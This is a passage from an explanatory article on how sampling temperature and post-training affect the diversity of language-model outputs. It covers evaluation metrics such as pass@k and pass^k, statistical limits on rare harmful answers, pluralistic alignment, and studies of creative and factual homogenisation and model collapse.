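Real training can fall short of this because it learns only from sampled attempts. If a problem has a 0.1 percent success rate, 16 attempts will all fail 98 percent of the time, and training then gets no signal about what a right answer looks like. Updates from easier problems change the same weights and can lower the success rate on this one. If this is the main cause, more attempts per problem or better exploration should reduce the loss.

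Pass@k with a very large k is also a questionable measure of ability. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one 63 percent of the time. A base model whose answers vary benefits more from such luck than a trained model that keeps giving the same answer. Checking the reasoning as well as the final answer would remove some of this advantage.

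The Olmo 3 results from Karouzos and colleagues are inconclusive. On grade-school mathematics, all the models solved between 94 and 97 percent of the problems within 16 attempts, despite the large differences in single-try accuracy described earlier. So training had mainly changed how reliably the models found an answer. But the problems were so easy with 16 attempts that the test left almost no room for a gain or a loss.

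### Correct once and correct every time

For many uses, the opposite of pass@k matters more. A score written pass^k gives the chance that all k attempts are right, which is pᵏ if the attempts are independent. Two models with 90 percent accuracy can differ greatly on both scores:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 90% of questions | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Solves every question 90% of the time | 90% | 99.99% | 66% |

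The more varied model is better for a researcher who can check the answers and worse for a business that needs each one to be right.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this gap in current models with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions were grouped into families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models scored between 96 and 98 percent on a single try, and all five reached 100 percent on the family version of pass@4. But they averaged 85.8 percent when they had to answer correctly across repeated attempts and variants. One of the lowest-scoring models in the comparison got 18.6 percent.

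Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one model in a test group had got wrong, so the questions are harder for models than a random set of easy questions would be. The gap also comes partly from differences between the variants, so changing the temperature wouldn't necessarily close it. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers.

### When low temperature is the right choice

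A low temperature makes a test easier to repeat because it reduces differences between runs. Larsen found that a single run of Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the verdict from repeated samples 98.7 percent of the time under greedy decoding and 90.3 percent at a temperature of 1. A developer may need many sampled runs to tell whether a small change improved a model. Yi-1.5-9B's programming scores had a standard deviation of 4.9 points between runs, so it would take about 25 runs to reduce the uncertainty in the average to one point.

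A greedy test can give the same score every time and still misrepresent the output users get. Llama-3-8B's greedy programming score was 26.7 points above its sampled average, and repeating the greedy run wouldn't have revealed the gap. Greedy testing is appropriate when the deployed system also decodes greedily, as a program that extracts dates from documents might. It is also appropriate when earlier tests have found no such gap, as in *EVALOOOP*.

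Greedy decoding can also trap a reasoning model in a repetitive loop, so the test understates its ability. Outside testers can't run a greedy test on the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models that no longer accept a temperature setting. They have to sample at the developer's settings, which at least match what most users get.

### What a test report should state

A test result is hard to interpret unless readers know the temperature, truncation rule and amount of reasoning allowed in the test, as well as the settings users will have. For ability tests, evaluators should also state the number of attempts and whether the score is a greedy result, an average over samples, pass@k, a majority vote or pass^k.

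For rare behaviour, a test report should give the number of samples and an upper limit on the behaviour's probability. Scholten and colleagues use a standard formula for this limit. When a test finds no harmful answers in n samples, the 95 percent limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3 ÷ n.

| Samples of one prompt, none harmful | 95% upper limit on the probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
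| 300 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Adding prompts to a test lowers the limit it can place on the average rate of harmful responses, but lowering the limit for each prompt takes more samples per prompt. If testers draw 300 samples for each of 313 prompts and find nothing harmful, the limit on the average rate across those prompts is about 0.003 percent. The limit for any one prompt is still 1 percent, so the test could miss a single risky prompt. Testers should report both limits, along with how many wordings of each request they tried and how often the judge makes mistakes.

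The limit applies only at the settings used in the test. In the two-answer example, finding no harmful answers in 300 samples at T = 0.5 limits the harmful answer's probability to 1 percent at that temperature. But an answer with a 1 percent probability at T = 0.5 has a probability of about 9 percent at T = 1.

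## What does narrow output cost users, groups and later models?

Variety is useful for some requests and harmful for others. A thousand people who ask for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller should all get the same correct answer. A model that refuses a dangerous request 99 times in 100 would be better if it refused every time. Giving the same café name to a thousand people is a problem, but each of them may like the name, and nobody judging one answer at a time would notice the repetition.

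*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models could predict the way groups of people had answered multiple-choice questions from 20 datasets, including moral dilemmas and opinion surveys. A score of 100 means a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than assuming that every option is equally popular. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Instruction tuning improved predictions where most people agreed and worsened them where people were divided. Following instructions better helped the tuned models, but their predictions also had lower entropy, which made them less accurate when opinions were spread out. The tuned models wrote their predictions as percentages, which worked better for them than reading off their token probabilities, so the narrowing affected even their descriptions of other people's views.

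### Three ways to represent disagreement

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three kinds of pluralism. An Overton-pluralistic model, named after the Overton window (the range of views that a public considers acceptable), presents all the reasonable answers to a question. A steerable model answers from a particular perspective on request. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

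Suppose 60 percent of a town's residents want to ban cars from the centre and 40 percent don't. The table shows what happens if a model always gives the same response to the same prompt.

| Aim | A response that meets it | Effect of a fixed response |
|---|---|---|
| One acceptable answer | Either view, with reasons | Each user gets an acceptable answer, but all hear the same side |
| Overton pluralism | Both views together | None, if the response includes both |
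| Steerable pluralism | The shopkeepers' view, on request | Hides any disagreement among shopkeepers |
| Distributional pluralism | "Ban" in 60% of responses | One view disappears |

A model can therefore have zero entropy and still present every reasonable view. Collapse harms Overton pluralism only if the standard response leaves views out, and steerable pluralism if the model keeps its default opinion when a user asks for another. When people disagree, collapse always harms distributional pluralism. If a model answered "ban" every time, the total variation distance between its answers and the town's opinions would be 0.4.

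Sorensen and colleagues point out drawbacks to all three approaches. Listing every view can create false balance, steering can produce stereotypes, and matching a population's views reproduces its harmful opinions in proportion. Someone also has to choose which population to match. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, asks developers to state whose judgments define success.

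An assistant can be both reliable and pluralistic. For example, it can refuse dangerous requests every time and also present both sides of a local dispute every time. Random variation between opinions is mainly useful for simulating a population, and Sorensen and colleagues accept that it is undesirable where a model's behaviour must be tightly controlled. In creative work, however, users benefit when other people get different answers.

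### Similar stories

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by people with stories by ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The 44 prompts came from a Reddit writing forum. Each had two human stories posted within 15 minutes of each other, so neither writer was likely to have copied the other. Each model wrote two stories per prompt. Given one story as a reference, a judge chose which of two others had the more similar narrative.

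For the full comparison, GPT-5 broke each story down into themes, actions and outcomes, and an embedding model measured how similar the results were. This method agreed with human annotators 82 percent of the time. When the reference story was written by a model, a human story was closer to it than a model's story only 9 to 17 percent of the time. Even when the reference was written by a person, another person's story was closer to it than a model's only 31 percent of the time.

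The last result makes sense if the models' stories lie near the middle of the range of human stories, just as the centre of a circle is closer to each point on the edge than most of those points are to one another. A typical story can be a good one, and a reader who wants a single story may lose nothing. But many readers, or one reader over many evenings, lose variety when all their stories come from near that middle.

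### A narrower range of facts

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked whether models also repeat the same facts. They gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics, split the responses into 70 million claims, and grouped claims that meant the same thing. They measured diversity as the effective number of different claims, calculated from entropy.

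The models were compared with up to 40 web pages from a Google search on each topic. The web pages averaged 3,110 effective claims and the best model, GPT-5, averaged 2,621, so search was at least 18.7 percent more diverse. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reports this as GPT-5 being "18.7 per cent less varied", but the correct figure for that comparison is about 15.7 percent. Both percentages are lower bounds because the search results had not always been cut down to the same level of completeness as the models' output.

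Diversity had risen over three years in every model family except Qwen. Letting a model retrieve web pages before answering also raised diversity, from an average of about 940 effective claims to about 1,600. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones. For topics tied to particular countries, the models' claims matched English Wikipedia more than the local-language version in five of eight countries, and did not match the local-language version significantly more in any of them.

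These numbers describe what many users would see collectively. Few people read 40 web pages or ask the same question in 200 ways, so the study doesn't show that one person learns less from a chatbot than from a search.

### Writing with a model's help

Most people who write with AI contribute something of their own, which could preserve variety. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*) examined this in over 880,000 texts, mostly Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts from 2018 onwards. The variance in writing complexity declined in all three collections after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But it had already been falling in the abstracts, and the amount of AI text in the news articles didn't reliably predict later changes in variance, so the declines may have causes other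 than AI.

The controlled part of the study is much smaller but provides stronger evidence. Sourati and colleagues took 1,000 Reddit texts and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite them. They report that rewriting cut the variance in complexity by 21 to 50 percent. In their main comparison, the variance fell significantly in 10 of 12 combinations of model, instruction and type of text. It rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111 when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, but that change was not significant on their main test.

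Rewriting mostly preserved meaning but removed clues about the author. A classifier's score for guessing an author's age group fell from 0.351 to 0.260, close to the 0.244 expected from random guessing. The errors were also skewed, with classifiers more often mistaking Republican authors for Democrats. Losing such clues protects privacy but makes writing less useful to psychologists who look for signs of depression in it.

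Ideas from a model affect content as well as style. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories. One group worked alone, another could request one story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had used AI.

| | One idea available | Up to five ideas available |
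|---|---|---|
| Novelty rating | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness rating | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories, in points out of 100 | +0.87 | +0.72 |

The increases in similarity were about a tenth of the range among people working alone, which was only 8.1 points. The least creative writers gained the most from AI, while the most creative gained almost nothing. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but the group produces a narrower range of stories.

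How people use the model makes a large difference to how varied their writing is. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026), 644 people wrote metaphors for experiences such as a boring class. Some wrote alone, some received five metaphors from GPT-4o, and some thought of their own metaphor and got help only with explaining it. The table shows how similar each metaphor was to the average of the others in its group, so lower numbers mean more variety.

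| Writers | No AI | AI explains the writer's idea | AI suggests ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.426 | 0.457 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.409 | 0.451 |

Help with explanations barely changed the variety of the metaphors. But when Dong and Yakura included the explanations in the comparison, both AI groups produced more uniform work than the people who wrote alone. The similarity was in the parts the model supplied. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) describes a consistent result from an earlier experiment by Padmakumar and He. People who wrote with a feedback-tuned model produced less varied content, and the researchers traced this to the text the model had contributed.

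### Decoding, post-training and shared use

A low temperature accounts for part of the narrowing. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) measured coverage, the share of human responses with at least one model output nearby in embedding space. It compared five open models with a second human sample of the same size.

| Task | T = 0.3 | T = 1 | Second human sample |
|---|---|---|---|
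| Uses for everyday objects | 20.8% | 49.5% | 88.9% |
| Lists of unrelated words | 22.0% | 55.2% | 89.4% |
| Harry Potter fan fiction | 39.9% | 53.4% | 88.5% |

Raising the temperature more than doubled coverage on the first two tasks, but coverage remained far below the human level. Yang, Wenger and So warn that some of the extra outputs fell outside the range of human responses and might be less useful. But at T = 1, 91.7 percent of the models' suggested uses for objects were inside that range, about the same as the 90.0 percent in the second human sample.

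Post-training limits how much raising the temperature can increase diversity. Thennal and Hatzel tested successive versions of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. After instruction tuning alone, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 reduced the model's similarity to itself from 99.2 to 76.9 percent. The same increase barely changed the similarity of the versions with preference training and reinforcement learning. Dong and Yakura gave models the backgrounds of their real participants and raised the temperature as high as 2. Similarity levelled off at about 0.50, which was higher than in the least varied human group. Only GPT-4o mini at a temperature of 2 fell below that level, and one in seven of its words was gibberish.

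Sharing a model can also make a culture less varied, but only when the model's answers are less varied than its users' own or when everyone follows the same advice. If the model's answers were as varied as the population's, two users would get matching answers no more often than two people would think of them independently. *AI and jobs* (2025) cites Riedl and Bogert's study of 52,000 chess players, in which AI feedback improved individual play but made opening moves more alike. Chess analysis doesn't depend on text decoding or on training with human preferences, so this convergence must come from players following similar recommendations.

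Some of the sameness also comes from many people sending the same short request. *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation* (2026) found that people who had access to 300 story plots, generated using ten different personas, wrote stories as varied as those of people without AI. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) found that adding an imagined author's biography to a request for a novel's first chapter lowered the average similarity by more than 0.1.

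### Fewer choices for raters

Narrow outputs can also carry over into later training, because preference data can't show that people want a kind of reply the model never produces. Suppose a user writes about the death of a relative, and some people would prefer a reply that mentions faith. If the model gives such a reply 5 percent of the time, a set of four samples has only a 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5 percent chance of containing at least one. In the other sets, religious and secular raters can choose only among secular replies, so the data doesn't show that they disagree about mentioning faith.

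In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among responses to everyday requests, including some responses selected to express different values. People's preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 models answered the same requests in English at a temperature of 1, the values they expressed matched only 41 percent of people's preference scores. On average, a set of four sampled responses included one with traditional values 15 percent of the time. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 didn't consistently help.

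They asked one model to write four responses together that represented diverse values. The share of sets with a traditional response rose to 60 percent. Models trained on such sets also learned these preferences better than models trained on ordinary samples from 21 different models. The models could already express the missing values, so the problem was that the candidates had been drawn independently.

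### Less exploration in reward training

Reward training, which learns only from sampled outputs, has a similar weakness. Suppose a model chooses between two answers with rewards of 1 and 0, and gives the better one a probability of p. The average reward is p. If θ is the difference between the two logits, then

d(average reward) / dθ = p × (1 − p)

This slope determines how strongly training pushes the model towards the better answer. At p = 0.1 it is 0.09. If earlier training has cut p to 0.001, the slope is about 0.001, so the push is 90 times weaker for the same reward. A good but unusual answer can therefore become hard to recover once early training has made it rare. Zhang, Milli and colleagues cite several theoretical papers that also conclude that preference learning needs variation in the training signal.

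### Learning from selected model text

Rare cases can also disappear when one model is trained on another's text. Suppose an answer has a probability of 1 percent, each new model learns the previous one's sampled answers perfectly, and developers always sample at T = 0.9. Although no single round looks drastic, after ten rounds the combined temperature is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and the answer's probability is about 1 in 530,000.

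Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, analysed a simpler system with no sharpening. Each generation fits a normal distribution to its training data and then generates n new samples. If these replace the old data, the variance eventually shrinks to zero, because random errors accumulate and nothing restores the lost extremes. If the new samples join the old data, the average variance settles at a fraction

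α = sin(π/√n) ÷ (π/√n)

of its original value. With 200 samples per round, that is about 99 percent, so keeping the real data nearly solves the problem.

Diversity is lost again when the new samples are selected. Qiao and colleagues proved that if each round keeps only the samples closest to a fixed target, the variance falls to zero even when all the real data stays in the pool. This happens because every addition lies near the target and the real data becomes a smaller share of the pool. After 99 additions, each as large as the original dataset, real data makes up only 1 percent of the total. Their main example is a hospital that checks artificial patient records against its own patients and discards types of case that are real but unfamiliar to it. They reduced the loss of diversity by combining references from several institutions without sharing the underlying records.

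The proof depends on the share of real data shrinking towards zero. If real data always makes up 20 percent of the pool, the variance can't fall below 20 percent of its original value. Language is also far more complicated than a normal distribution, so the result shows how selection can remove rare cases, but not how quickly this will happen in commercial models.

### How large is the loss?

In studies, work that people create with AI is slightly more similar than work they create without it. de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies. *Generative AI makes creative output more homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper on the same analysis, reports an average effect of 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores are normally distributed, a random AI-assisted work would be more typical of its group than a random unassisted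 one about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if AI had no effect. Publication bias didn't explain the result, and the effect was stronger when the task limited the range of possible ideas.

A small average effect can still matter when millions of people use a few models. It may also understate the effect when people have a model do the whole task. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which human essays added two to eight times as much to collective diversity as essays by GPT-4. However, *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) notes that most experiments cover only a few fixed combinations of models, tasks and users. These experiments therefore provide little evidence of how a whole culture would change.

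Culture may adapt as readers tire of a common style and reward writers who avoid it, and as people learn to use AI for polishing rather than for ideas. De Rooij and Biskjaer describe the change as a reorganisation of creative diversity rather than a loss of creativity. They also report signs that the similarity can persist after people stop working with AI, so adaptation may not be automatic. Individual writers also have a reason not to adapt, since those in Doshi and Hauser's experiment got better ratings by accepting the model's ideas.

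Some of the lost variety consisted of errors. Earlier tests of Olmo 3 showed this for one set of programming problems. The model also lost much of its diversity on questions about contested values, and that loss is harder to dismiss because those questions have no agreed answer. Rewriting an essay can make its style more uniform partly by correcting mistakes, and many authors would welcome those corrections. Wright and colleagues didn't check whether the claims they counted were true, so some of the extra variety in the web pages may have been misinformation.
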